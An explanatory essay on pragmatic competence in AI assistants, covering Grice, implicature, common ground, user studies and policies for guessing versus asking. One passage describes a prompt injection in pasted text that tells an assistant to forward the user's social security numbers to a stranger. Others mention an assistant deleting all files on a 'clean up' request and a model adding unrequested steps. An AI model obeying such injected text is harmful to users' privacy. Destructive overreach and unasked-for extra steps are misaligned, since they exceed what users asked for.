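# Pragmatic competence in AI assistants: why it is needed and why tests of literal meaning can miss it

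## Literal meaning and intended meaning

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics and philosophy that studies how context turns a sentence's literal meaning into the meaning a speaker intends. Semantics studies literal meaning, which depends only on a sentence's words and grammar, not on who says it or where. People with pragmatic competence can work out what others mean and can word their own messages so that others understand them as intended. Whether machines have this competence has become a practical question with AI assistants, which talk with users and today usually run on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Users leave a lot unsaid when they talk to an assistant, as they do with people, so an assistant that understands only literal meaning will often misunderstand them. A benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring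 rule) that covers only literal meaning may not reveal this.

*Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of research on language in context, gives the example "It's nice out today." A friend who says this on a free Saturday may be proposing a walk. After a week of rain, the same words draw a contrast with yesterday, and from someone who has just come in soaked they are ironic. In each case the sentence literally describes the weather outdoors that day as pleasant, but the speaker uses that description for a different purpose. Even the literal meaning depends partly on the situation, since "today" and "out" refer to different days and places depending on when and where the sentence is said.

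A hearer who lacks the right context can take irony literally. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Implicature*, Wayne Davis imagines a truck driver crossing the Rocky Mountains in a blizzard who radios a dispatcher in sunny Denver that the weather is lovely. The dispatcher cannot see the snow, so she may take him at his word and conclude that he will arrive on time.

### Grice and the rules of conversation

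Most later work on the gap between words and intentions starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). In his opening example, someone is asked how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker has said only that the friend hasn't been to prison, but has suggested that he is the sort to be tempted. Grice coined the word "implicature" for something a speaker conveys without saying it, which the hearer works out.

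How does the hearer work it out? Grice's answer is that talk is normally a joint effort with some purpose, however loose, and that each party expects the other to contribute what that purpose requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle and spelled it out in four groups of maxims:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack evidence for.
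- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Grice thought his conversational maxims also applied to other cooperative activities. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. A cook mixing a cake does not expect to be handed a good book, or even an oven cloth, at that stage.

Hearers can infer what speakers leave unsaid because they assume that speakers are following the maxims. A driver standing by a stopped car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was closed, so it implies that the garage is probably open and has petrol to sell. Sometimes a speaker conveys a message by openly breaking a maxim. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a philosophy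 job and mentions only the candidate's excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher knows the pupil and knows the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that he thinks the candidate is no good at philosophy. In other cases, two maxims conflict. A man planning a trip asks his companion where a friend lives, and the companion answers "somewhere in the South of France". The man infers that his companion does not know the town, since a more exact answer would have been a guess.

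The assumption that speakers cooperate is an idealisation, as critics have pointed out. In Davis's example, a prosecutor asks a defendant whether he was at the bank on the day of the robbery, and the defendant answers that he took his mother to the hospital that day. He conveys that he was not at the bank, and he may be doing so in order to mislead. The idealisation fits an assistant's ordinary work better. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a successful conversational agent will have to learn and respect the maxims, but add that what counts as enough information, or as relevant, changes from one setting to another. The maxims alone therefore do not settle how an assistant should talk.

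### From "some" to "not all"

A speaker who says "some of the apples are red" usually conveys that some are not. Fried and colleagues trace this to the alternatives the speaker passed over. In full, the hearer's reasoning runs:

1. The speaker has said that some of the apples are red. By its literal meaning the sentence is true if two apples out of ten are red, and just as true if all ten are.
2. The speaker could have said "all of the apples are red". That sentence is no longer, and it is stronger: whenever it is true the "some" sentence is true too, but not the other way round.
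3. The speaker is presumably following the maxim of Quantity, and it matters to the conversation whether all the apples are red.
4. A speaker who believed that all of them were red would therefore have said so. So this speaker does not believe it.
5. The speaker has looked at the apples and has a view on the matter: either that all are red or that not all are.
6. Step 4 excludes the view that all are red. The speaker therefore believes that not all are, can expect the hearer to see this, and has done nothing to prevent it.

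Step 5 is easy to overlook. Write B(p) for "the speaker believes that p". Step 4 gives only ¬B(all), the absence of a belief. To conclude B(not all), the hearer must also assume that the speaker is informed, B(all) ∨ B(not all). Without that assumption, the conclusion doesn't follow. If someone asks whether you know that all athletes smoke, and you reply that some do, you convey that you don't know about the rest. Davis uses this example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to argue that "not all" is not even the default reading of "some". Researchers have since put this kind of reasoning into a mathematical model of speaker and listener.

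An implicature can be told apart from literal meaning because it can be cancelled. A speaker can say "Some of the apples are red; in fact, all of them are" without contradiction, because the second half removes the suggestion of "not all" and leaves the first half true. An entailment, which must be true if the sentence is true, cannot be cancelled this way. "All of the apples are red" entails that some are, so adding "but none of them is" would be a contradiction. Context can also cancel an implicature. If the speaker has clearly seen only the top layer of the crate, "some of the apples are red" suggests nothing about the layers below.

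The test is a good guide to implicature but not a definition of it. Davis gives the example of someone who asks "Is Tom 65 or blind?" and is told "Tom is 65." The answer implicates "yes," but that "yes" also follows logically from Tom's being 65, so the speaker cannot take it back without contradiction ("Tom is 65, but he isn't 65 or blind").

### Requests in the form of questions

Speakers also use sentences to promise, warn, refuse, apologise and request, and philosophers call each of these a speech act. Often the form of a sentence suggests one act while the speaker performs another. "Can you pass the salt?" is grammatically a question about ability, but at a dinner table it is a request. *Indirect Speech Acts*, by the philosopher John Searle, appeared in the same 1975 volume as Grice's essay and analyses such cases as two acts at once. According to a summary by the publisher John Benjamins,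 Searle explains that nobody can sensibly request the salt from a person who cannot reach it, so asking about the ability raises a condition for the request, and the hearer recognises the request.

The same thing happens with an assistant. A user who pastes in a letter and types "can you translate this into Polish?" wants the translation, so "yes" would answer the literal question but be useless. But a user who is choosing between products and asks "can you translate into Polish?", with no letter attached, may want to know whether the assistant has that ability. The grammar is nearly identical, and only the situation distinguishes the two requests. Fried and colleagues give the example of a robot with a faulty gripper, for which "can you pass the salt?" may be a sincere question.

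### Presupposition, common ground and convention

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted in saying something else. "Alex stopped smoking" presupposes that Alex used to smoke, and a user who asks an assistant "why did the airline cancel my flight?" presupposes that the airline cancelled it. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, describes presupposing as a social attitude in which a speaker takes something for granted as shared background and assumes that the others do too. Speakers can use this to introduce new information without announcing it. In Stalnaker's example, a woman says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Her colleague may not have known she had a sister, but he sees that she is treating this as known, has no reason to doubt her, and accepts it, which linguists call accommodation. An assistant asked to draft her apology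 for missing the meeting also needs to accept that she has a sister, without asking her to confirm it.

The shared background is the common ground of a conversation, the information that the parties take themselves to share. Two people can know the same fact without it being common ground. Bart Geurts gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024). If Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then sends Barney the same message separately, both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she writes to both of them in one email, each knows that the other knows, and the fact becomes common ground between them. On a strict definition, each must also believe that the other believes that he believes it, and so on without end, which has led to a long argument about whether finite minds can have common ground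 so defined.

The psychologist Herbert Clark describes common ground as, in effect, the sum of people's mutual knowledge, beliefs and suppositions (*Using Language*, 1996, "Common Ground" chapter). He distinguishes common ground based on joint experience from common ground based on shared membership in a community, such as dentists or speakers of English. With an assistant, the joint experience is mostly the conversation so far. When a user writes "make the second one shorter", the assistant can tell what "the second one" refers to only from that conversation. A user who mentions a "myocardial infarction" is using the medical community's vocabulary, but may or may not be a doctor.

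People establish common ground by asking, confirming and correcting until they are satisfied that they have understood each other, a process known as grounding. The entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes a real exchange in which Roger haltingly asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car. Nina checks that she has heard him ("Have a car?"), Roger confirms, and she then answers no. An assistant does the same kind of checking when it asks which of two attached files the user means.

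Much of what people share is convention. In a 1969 book, the philosopher David Lewis explained conventions as solutions to coordination problems, stable once a group has settled on them but arbitrary, because another solution would have worked as well. A dog is usually called "dog" in English, "chien" in French and "hond" in Dutch, and each word works equally well as long as everyone around uses it. Small groups also form conventions. People who work together daily start with long descriptions of the things they handle and end up with short names. A user and an assistant may do the same in an afternoon, shortening "the budget table with last year's figures taken out" to "the clean table".

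### Six kinds of context

Fried and colleagues sort the context that shapes meaning into six kinds. They treat four of these as parts of common ground: social norms, task goals, common knowledge and discourse. The other two are what the parties can see and what they can physically do. The middle column below gives examples from their survey, and the last column adds a parallel case with an assistant.

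| Kind of context | Example | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Social and communicative norms | "Carl ate some of the cookies" conveys that he left some | "Some of the tests pass" tells the user that others fail |
| Task goals | "Did you get my email?" is a request for a reply, or a real question while fixing a connection | "Can you see the attachment?" is a request to read it, or a check on the upload |
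| Common knowledge | "Green" from a fashion designer suggests a typical green, not olive; from someone with few colour words it does not | "A light meal" means one thing from a marathon runner and another from a patient after surgery |
| Discourse | In "a dog bounded into the room... it barked", "it" is the dog | "Try that again, but formal" refers to the last draft |
| Visual information | "The black one" can pick out a dark grey object if all the others are lighter | "What's wrong with the left one?" depends on the user's photo |
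| Embodied interaction | "Can you pass the salt?" put to a robot with a faulty gripper | "Turn it down" in a car may mean the radio or the heating |

### Where literal meaning ends

Scholars agree that there is a boundary between literal meaning and what context adds, but disagree about where it lies. They have argued most about the inference derived above, from "some" to "not all".

Following that derivation, Griceans hold that "some" literally means "at least some" and that "not all" comes from reasoning about the speaker. The difficulty is that the same reasoning predicts an inference nobody makes. "Several athletes smoke" is also stronger than "some athletes smoke", so a speaker who says "some" should convey that it is false that several do. Davis, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concludes that the derivation looks convincing only because we already know what it should conclude.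 He prefers to treat "not all" as a custom of using "some", which people learn along with the language.

Relevance theorists, who follow Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, replace Grice's maxims with the single idea that hearers take the easiest interpretation that is worth the effort and stop there. In their view, hearers use context well before they reach any implicature. If someone says that Alice ran to the edge of the cliff and jumped, the linguist Robyn Carston counts "off the cliff" as part of what the speaker has explicitly communicated, although the speaker never said those words. Sperber argues in *The myth of 'scalar implicature'* that the inferences called scalar implicatures, such as the one from "some" to "not all", are "never scalar and rarely implicatures". Critics object that nobody has a way to measure relevance or mental effort, so the theory cannot predict any particular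 reading.

Others, including the linguists Gennaro Chierchia, Danny Fox and Benjamin Spector, attribute the "not all" inference to grammar. They posit a silent counterpart of "only" in the sentence, which turns "some" into "only some" before the hearer has reasoned about anyone's intentions. They can point out that "not all" can arise inside a larger sentence. Suppose a user tells an assistant: "If some of the files are corrupt, delete those; if all of them are, stop and tell me." If "some" meant only "at least some", both instructions would apply when every file was corrupt, and they would conflict. Without noticing, readers take the first to cover "some but not all". Grice's reasoning starts from assertions, but the speaker has not asserted that any file is corrupt. A Gricean can reply that the reader adjusts the word's meaning on the spot to avoid the conflict. Nicholas Asher takes a middle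 position, in which semantics and pragmatics interact and the structure of the surrounding discourse helps determine whether readers draw the inference.

The disagreement is mainly about which mechanism produces "not all", and much less about what an ordinary hearer understands. Research on language models still mostly uses Grice's vocabulary. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of the available tests, define implicature in his terms. In their example, a customer asks a shopkeeper whether he sells paste, and he answers that he sells rubber cement.

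## What users leave unsaid and what an assistant must work out

The shopkeeper who has no paste and mentions rubber cement has guessed what his customer wants to do, which is to stick one thing to another. People who write to an AI assistant rely on guesses like this all the time. They ask for a translation without saying who will read it, or for a shorter draft without saying how short. Fried and colleagues built on this habit an argument that assistants need pragmatic competence. It has three premises:

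1. People talk in order to get things done. To do it efficiently, they often only sketch what they mean and let the context complete it.
2. Language models and other systems that deal directly with people will meet such sketches, and have to complete them much as a human listener would.
3. The models of 2022 had little or no direct access to most of the context that people use for this. They worked from text, which is an incomplete and unreliable record of a situation.

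The first two premises are enough to establish the need for pragmatic competence. The premise about access explains why the models of the time fell short, so if it is out of date, assistants may fail less often but still need the skill just as much. Fried and colleagues supported that premise with tests in which models matched people on some pragmatic tasks but struggled with others, such as those involving a breach of social expectations, even though the same models did very well on benchmarks of literal meaning. This evidence fits the premise only loosely, because the tests described each situation in writing and so gave the model the relevant context. If missing context caused the failures, it was missing during training.

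### What assistants can now see

The premise about access has weakened the most. By 2026 an assistant can typically look at a photo or screenshot, read files, search the web and keep notes about a user between conversations. With the user's permission, it can also open a mailbox or calendar. An assistant that runs code or books a ticket also sees some effects of its actions. But assistants rarely find out what happened to a letter they drafted, or whether the recipient took offence.

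Assistants still cannot open some of the material users want help with. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations from the spring of 2026 on Claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's assistant. It describes users who pasted in code or articles because the assistant could not access them, and others who uploaded screenshots when links would not open.

Access was only part of the problem in earlier systems. In *Expanding the Set of Pragmatic Considerations in Conversational AI*, Seals and Shalin (2023) collected failures from research papers and from their own use of chatbots and voice assistants. All the replies were grammatical, but no competent human speaker would have given them.

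| What the user said or wanted | What the system did | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| A route to Cleveland, and whether construction would slow the trip | Gave directions only | Half of the request |
| A ticket to "Newark, sorry New York" | Listed places called Newark | The user's correction |
| "Is there a heat warning today?", from the United States | Offered an article about a British heat wave | Where the user was |
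| "Do I need gloves today?" | Reported that there would be little sun | What gloves are for |
| A reminder for "Friday August 4th", when Friday was the 5th | Set it for Thursday the 4th | That the day and the date conflicted |
| Help with a troubling thought, which the user had three times said was not distorted | Asked the user to rewrite it without distortions | The user's earlier answers |

Better access would have helped with the heat warning, but in most of the other cases the system already had the information it needed. The user's correction was in the same sentence as the mistake, and the assistant that talked about sunshine had the forecast. Seals and Shalin also gave ChatGPT an older test question in which somebody had emptied boxes of dishwashing detergent into a sack of flour. ChatGPT advised lifting the boxes off carefully and baking with the flour. They picked these cases to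 illustrate types of failure, so the examples don't show how often such failures happened or how assistants three years newer would respond.

Some of their complaints matter less now. They noted that ChatGPT users in 2023 had to spell out the style of answer they preferred, which an assistant with memory can now remember. They also warned that not everyone wants a system to use personal information, and that people who share less should not end up with a worse assistant. That problem has grown as assistants have gained access to more personal information.

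More context can also make a request harder to interpret. Suppose a user writes "remind Anna about Thursday". An assistant without access to the user's address book or calendar has to ask who Anna is. An assistant with access to both may find two Annas and three appointments on Thursday, and it has to work out which Anna and which appointment the user means.

### Inferring a traveller's plan

In 1980, the computer scientists James Allen and Raymond Perrault gave one of the earliest detailed accounts of how a machine could work out what a user leaves unsaid. They described a program that acted as the clerk at a railway information desk. In their best-known example, a traveller asks when the Montreal train leaves, and the clerk gives the time and adds the gate, which the traveller didn't ask for.

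The program treats talk as a kind of action. Every action, spoken or not, has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can do it, and effects, which hold afterwards. A person who wants something builds a plan by chaining actions together until their effects add up to the goal. The program runs this in reverse, from an action it has observed to the plan that would make sense of it:

1. The traveller has asked a question. On its surface this is a request that the clerk tell the traveller the departure time.
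2. Anyone who wants an action done plausibly wants its effects. The effect of telling is that the traveller knows the time, so the traveller plausibly wants to know the time.
3. The program expects people at the desk to be there for one of two reasons, to board a train or to meet one. A departure time is useful for boarding and of little use for meeting someone, so the traveller probably plans to board the Montreal train.
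4. The clerk, being cooperative, adopts that goal and looks for obstacles to it. To board, the traveller must be at the right place at the right time.
5. The question shows that the traveller does not know the time, and nothing suggests that the traveller knows the place.
6. The clerk removes both obstacles in one reply.

Real clerks do much the same. In an exchange recorded at a Toronto station in the 1970s, a passenger said only "The eight-fifty to Montreal?" and the clerk confirmed the train and added "Gate seven." Taken literally, the passenger's words were barely a question. But the passenger already knew the time, so the gate was most likely the information they still needed.

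The first traveller probably did not mean to ask for the gate. Perrault and Allen's *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* distinguishes between wants that a hearer infers and requests that a speaker intends. Someone who hears "Can you tell me the secret?" may take it as a plain yes-or-no question, guess that the speaker would like to know the secret, and kindly tell it. If the hearer instead recognises that the speaker intended this guess, the request is part of what the speaker meant, even though the words and the reply are the same. In another example, a customer asks a shop assistant where the steaks are and gets the answer "How many do you want?", although the customer may have meant to get them without help.

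An assistant has to infer both what the user is asking for and what else the user needs to know. If it misses an indirect request, it has misunderstood the user, but if it gives a departure time without the gate, it has understood the question and been less useful than it could have been.

The same account explains which sentences can serve as requests. "I want the salt" can, because it reveals a goal that the hearer may adopt. "Does he want to pass the salt?" normally cannot, because learning the answer would not help the speaker get the salt. An earlier theory had listed the permitted forms, and Perrault and Allen objected that a list does not explain why those forms are permitted.

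None of the inferences in Allen and Perrault's program is certain. Several can apply to the same sentence, so heuristics rate how plausible each outcome is. For example, a parent who sees a child off at the station and asks "Do you know when the train leaves?" may want only a yes. The program could cope because it handled only short exchanges with few possible goals. A language model has learned from its training text much of what Allen and Perrault had to write in by hand about why people go to stations. But its users may want almost anything, and it can't tell them the gate unless it can look it up.

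The clerk's reply also serves both aims that Fried and colleagues set for systems that talk with people, which are to communicate successfully and efficiently. Communication succeeds when the other person ends up with the right object, action or belief. Its efficiency depends on what it demands of both parties, for instance in time, in the length and complexity of their messages, or in the effort of understanding them. A clerk who gave only the time would still succeed once the traveller came back to ask about the gate, but that would take a second exchange. A clerk who recited the gate, the fares and every stop on the line would leave nothing out, but the traveller would have to pick out the useful part.

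### How people write to an assistant in 2026

The idea that people only sketch their meaning came from research on how they talk to each other. The study by Shao and colleagues at Stanford University suggests that people mostly do the same with machines, rather than writing full and exact instructions. The researchers analysed 249,834 conversations sampled at random from Claude.ai between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The most common rating for the specificity of users' language was 2, and the mean was 2.74. On this scale, 1 means vague goals with hardly any detail, 2 means a general direction without precision, and 3 means that key constraints are still missing. In 41% of the conversations, users asked for the whole result in one go.

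People do take more care when more depends on the answer, but their requests don't become much more specific. From the most trivial tasks to those with the highest stakes, average conversation length rose from 6.5 to 12.4 turns, while specificity rose by only 21%. Of the conversations with a definite task, 56% were in the top two levels of importance. That is about 37% of all conversations, since a third had no such task. The label "consequential" is fairly generous, as the examples include a school presentation on global politics. Even so, assistants will receive loosely worded requests well beyond small talk.

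There is only limited evidence that these ratings are accurate. For privacy reasons, the researchers never saw the conversations. Anthropic analysed them with its tool Clio, which uses a language model to label each conversation and group similar ones, and gave the researchers the totals. To check the labels, the researchers hand-labelled ten conversations per category from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared their labels with a model's. Agreement was 56% at first. They then reworded the instructions until it reached 100% on the same conversations, which is much weaker evidence of accuracy than 100% on new ones would have been. A further trial on 10,000 WildChat conversations tested whether the labels told conversations apart, not whether they were correct.

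Shao and colleagues also describe the scale inconsistently, as 1 to 5 when presenting the results but as 1 to 6 in their account of the method and in the instructions. They had lengthened it because the model tended to settle on 3. The mean of 2.74 is below the midpoint either way, but it should not be compared with ratings from a different five-point scale.

A request can also get a low rating without being underspecified, that is, without lacking information needed to fulfil it well. "What's the capital of Peru?", for example, contains no constraints and needs none. The ratings therefore show that users write loosely, but not how often this does any harm.

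### When loose requests cause trouble

The study's figures on friction come closer to that question. Shao and colleagues use the word for anything in a conversation that slows users down or gets in the way of their goal, and they found it in 49.7% of conversations. It would be a mistake to conclude that assistants misunderstand people half of the time. The category takes in wrong answers, disappointed expectations and failed attempts of every kind, and the sources of friction divide as follows:

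| Source of the friction | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| An underspecified request and a misreading by the model, each making the other worse | 42.0% |
| The model alone, mostly through limits on what it could do (28.5%) or invented content (8.3%) | 38.6% |
| The user alone, nearly always through an underspecified request | 19.4% |

Only the 42.0%, about 21% of all conversations, clearly involves a failure to work out what the user meant. Adding the cases that the labelling model classified as caused only by an underspecified request raises the share to about 30%. In the remaining cases, the assistant may have understood the request but been unable to carry it out, in which case better pragmatics would not have helped.

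Friction can also be useful. The category includes rounds of clarification, so an assistant that rightly stops to clarify an ambiguous request may add to the count. In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, users actively tried to get past it, most often by correcting the misunderstanding or supplying what was missing. When they did this, the labelling model judged the friction productive 61.8% of the time, meaning it led to a better result or a clearer understanding. Rewording the request tended to work less well.

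These figures could be too high or too low. The labelling model had only the transcript to judge by when deciding whether another model had misread a user, and it may have misread the same sentence in the same way. Users who did not notice a misreading, or who noticed and left, may have shown no visible friction. The sample also excludes Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's products for longer independent work, where an assistant may act on a wrong guess for some time before anyone notices.

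### Whether people prefer replies to what they implied

In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) tested whether users prefer an assistant's reply when it picks up what they have left unsaid. They used 30 of their own prompts, divided equally among three kinds of implied intent: seeking information, seeking guidance (as in "I don't know how to start this assignment"), and mainly expressing a feeling (as in "That was surprisingly fun"). Users expressing a feeling expect an acknowledgement before anything else.

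In the first experiment, 51 people and five language models sorted the prompts into the three kinds. The people agreed only moderately. On a typical prompt, 72% of them chose the most common label, and on the least clear one only 43% did, compared with about a third expected from random choice. GPT-4o matched the most common human label on 26 of the 30 prompts, GPT-4 on 22 and GPT-3.5 on 10. These models are all old now, and their scores varied widely, so the weak scores may not apply to current assistants.

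The researchers then had models answer each prompt in two ways. Both versions began from the same general instructions, but for one of them the researchers also told the model which kind of intent lay behind the prompt. In the second experiment 84 people rated single replies from 1 to 5, without knowing which version they had in front of them. Replies written with the extra guidance scored higher on relevance and on quality, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p < .001 for both). The gains were modest:

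| Kind of implied intent | Gain in relevance | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Wants guidance | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Expresses a feeling | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Wants information | 0.21 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

The effect was weakest for people who wanted information, though the differences between the three kinds were not statistically reliable. A weaker effect for these people makes sense, since a model that treats every message as a question will usually serve them well enough.

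In the third experiment, 29 new participants saw pairs of replies side by side and picked the one they preferred. They chose the reply written with knowledge of the intent in 196 of 290 choices (67.6%). This result deserves the least weight of any in the study because Hota and Jokinen drew the ten pairs from cases where ratings in the previous experiment differed by more than two points. The percentage therefore does not show how often people would prefer replies written with knowledge of the intent in ordinary cases.

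In both experiments with replies, the researchers also supplied the intent, so the model did not have to infer it. The results show that users benefit when the model reads them correctly. They do not measure the harm of a wrong reading, such as consoling someone who wanted repair instructions, which matters a lot when human readers disagree as much as these did. Some of the gain may also have had little to do with implicature. One prompt that participants saw, about trouble with deadlines at work, ended by asking outright for strategies and tools, so the extra guidance only repeated what the user had already said.

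## When to answer literally, when to infer and when to ask

Evaluators have to decide which reply counts as right before they can score replies to loosely worded requests. Hota and Jokinen's participants often disagreed about what a prompt implied, and even when everyone agrees on what a user wants, more than one reply can make sense. Suppose an assistant with access to a user's mailbox and calendar receives the request "tell Anna I can't make Thursday". It could send Anna exactly that message. It could look up Thursday's meeting, apologise for the user and offer Friday instead. Or it could first ask whether the user wants to suggest another day. These replies follow three different policies, each of which has defenders: follow the words, act on the inferred goal, or ask.

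### Following the words

People can predict what a literal assistant will do, and that gives them control over it. If the result is wrong, they can find the words that caused it and change them. This matters most to software developers, who may write an instruction once and run it thousands of times with nobody watching.

In 2025, Anthropic told customers in a guide to Claude 4 that it had trained these models to follow instructions more precisely than earlier ones, and that anyone who missed the older models' extra initiative might have to ask for it. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, went further. *The Ultimate Guide to Claude Opus 4.7* (Huryn, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to customers switching to the model that it "will not silently generalize". For example, if a user asks it to shorten the first heading, it leaves the others alone. Huryn also reports that this made the model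 worse than its predecessor on vague prompts, although it did better at coding and structured work.

Newer models have not simply become more literal, though. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, users complained that it ran checks they hadn't requested and added steps to tasks, according to Noqta's *Claude Opus 5 Is Verbose by Design* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog. This evidence is second-hand, but it is a reason to test each model instead of assuming a trend.

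The words of an instruction often leave the choice of action open. This weakens another argument that supporters of the literal policy can make, that it is safer because an assistant that never goes beyond its instructions cannot do damage by misjudging what somebody wants. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). Deleting the files and sorting them into folders would both leave a clean desktop, so the assistant can choose between them only by guessing the user's purpose.

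Literal reading also fails when a user accidentally leaves out a "not", or when a message contains instructions the user never meant to give. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for an email summarising it. The pasted text ends with an instruction to search the user's mail for "SSN" (US social security number) and forward any matches to a stranger. An assistant that obeyed every instruction would forward them. OpenAI wants the assistant to write the summary, point out the odd line and forward nothing unless the user asks again.

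The safety argument is stronger for actions an assistant takes on its own initiative. OpenAI wants the assistant to consider intent and context as well as wording, but forbids it to pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant may suggest ways to approach that person but must never message the colleague on its own. So an assistant can interpret a request broadly and still be strict about what the request permits. In the message to Anna, an apology is probably fine, since people expect one, but offering Friday commits the user to something they never mentioned.

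### Acting on the inferred goal

Some requests contain no instruction that an assistant could follow literally. A user may paste in an error message, hoping for an explanation, or code with a list of failed tests, hoping for a fix. Acting on the likely goal saves the user from having to spell it out, just as the railway clerk who added the gate saved the traveller a second question.

To make such guesses, OpenAI tells the assistant to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and to avoid trivial questions. This works less well for people with unusual needs, who will have to explain themselves more often. OpenAI doesn't let developers or users override the assistant's duty to consider a user's intent, but its advice on clarifying questions is a default that context alone can change.

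Anthropic's guidance on this point is more general. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave, says that helpfulness means care for people's deeper interests and intentions, not "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". Anthropic nevertheless trained Opus 4.7 to read prompts more literally. The two are compatible if the model considers people's intentions when interpreting a request and uses the literal reading to limit what it does unasked. But Opus 4.7's worse results on vague prompts suggest that a single model may struggle to do both.

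Askell and Carlsmith also compare strict rules with judgment for guiding a model. Rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are harder to manipulate, but they fail in situations that nobody foresaw. Judgment adapts to new situations but is less predictable. They generally prefer judgment, and reserve firm rules for cases where errors would be severe, where judgment may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. They were discussing a model's conduct as a whole, but the same conditions are a reasonable guide to when an assistant should stay close to the literal wording of a request, such as a request to transfer money, which meets all three.

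### Asking first

Asking a question protects against a wrong guess and leaves the decision with the user. OpenAI prefers that the assistant ask when an action would be hard to undo, even if the instruction looks clear. In one example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and to delete old promotional emails from the last six months. OpenAI wants the assistant to offer to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them, and counts going straight ahead as a violation. This may irritate a user who has just asked for a deletion, but emails from the last six months may not be "old", and a mass deletion is hard to reverse.

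An assistant can check several assumptions with one question. When a user asks for flights, a hotel and transfers for a business trip to London and says to book everything, OpenAI's example of a good reply lists the assistant's assumptions, including non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks the user to confirm them all at once.

For everyday requests, OpenAI normally wants the assistant to make an attempt and mention what further information would help. Its examples show where it draws the line:

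| Request | Reply OpenAI wants |
|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and add that the user may have meant another Rochester |
| The roster of "the giants" | Ask which team, unless the assistant remembers that the user follows one |
| A Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about the tone and any shared memories before writing |
| What a pill in a blurry photo is for | Ask for the name of the medication, and do not guess |
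| Code to translate into JavaScript, with only code as output | Translate it and note the assumed environment in a comment, without asking |

In the last case, a program may be reading the output, and a question would break it. The Valentine's card is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's default. A short draft followed by the same questions would take the user a few seconds to read and might help them see what they want, but OpenAI compares only questions without a draft and a generic draft without questions. An evaluator could reasonably give full marks to a reply that combines the two.

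According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI revised its Model Spec in December 2025 and again in August 2026. The notes list new guidance on teenage users and, in August, a clarification of how to handle false premises, but no change to the rules on guessing and asking. OpenAI also grades its models against the document, using tests that Guo and Wolfe (2026) introduced in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. An outside evaluator could use a developer's document as an answer key in the same way. The score would then measure how closely an assistant follows that developer's policy, so an assistant with a different policy could lose points for replies that its users like. The key would also have to vary by user, since asking is the wrong reply to someone who has written "no questions, just draft it".

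### Working out whether a question is worth it

OpenAI tells the assistant to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. A simple rule puts numbers on this. Let p be the chance that the assistant's best guess is right, C the cost of a wrong guess and a the cost of asking. Guessing then costs (1 − p) × C on average, and the assistant should ask when

(1 − p) × C > a.

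Suppose a wrong guess wastes 20 minutes of the user's time and a question takes one minute to read and answer. If the guess has a 90% chance of being right, guessing wastes 0.10 × 20 = 2 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. At 97%, guessing wastes 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 minutes on average, so it should go ahead. The two choices lose the same amount of time on average when p = 1 − a/C, where p is the chance that the guess is right, a is the time a question takes and C is the time a wrong guess wastes. Here p is 0.95.

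The rule also explains why OpenAI treats Rochester and the Giants differently. If reading a wrong answer takes 30 seconds and answering a question takes 10, the assistant should ask only when its best guess has less than a two-in-three chance of being right. Most people who ask about colleges in Rochester probably mean the city in New York, whereas "the giants" could be a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York or a baseball team in Japan. The assistant needs no separate rule for answering literally, because the literal reading is one more guess with its own chance of being right. Sometimes that chance is very high, so a fair test needs items on which the literal reply is best.

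The formula leaves out several things:

- **Questions that don't settle the matter.** The user may misunderstand the question or not know the answer. If the assistant gets the task right only 95% of the time after asking, the question raises its chances from 90% to 95% and saves 0.05 × 20 = 1 minute, which is exactly what it costs.
- **Stated assumptions.** An assistant can guess and say what it has guessed. If this lets the user catch a wrong guess after 3 minutes instead of 20, guessing at p = 0.90 costs 0.3 minutes on average, and the question is no longer worth a minute.
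- **Overconfidence.** The assistant has to estimate p itself. If it puts its chances at 97% but is right only 85% of the time, its guesses cost 3 minutes on average and it never asks.
- **Losses that minutes cannot measure.** OpenAI mentions a text meant for a user's spouse that goes to an ex. Other people can also bear the cost, as Anna would if she cleared her Friday for a meeting that nobody wanted.
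- **The effect of many questions.** OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming everything. A tenth question may then offer much less protection than the first.

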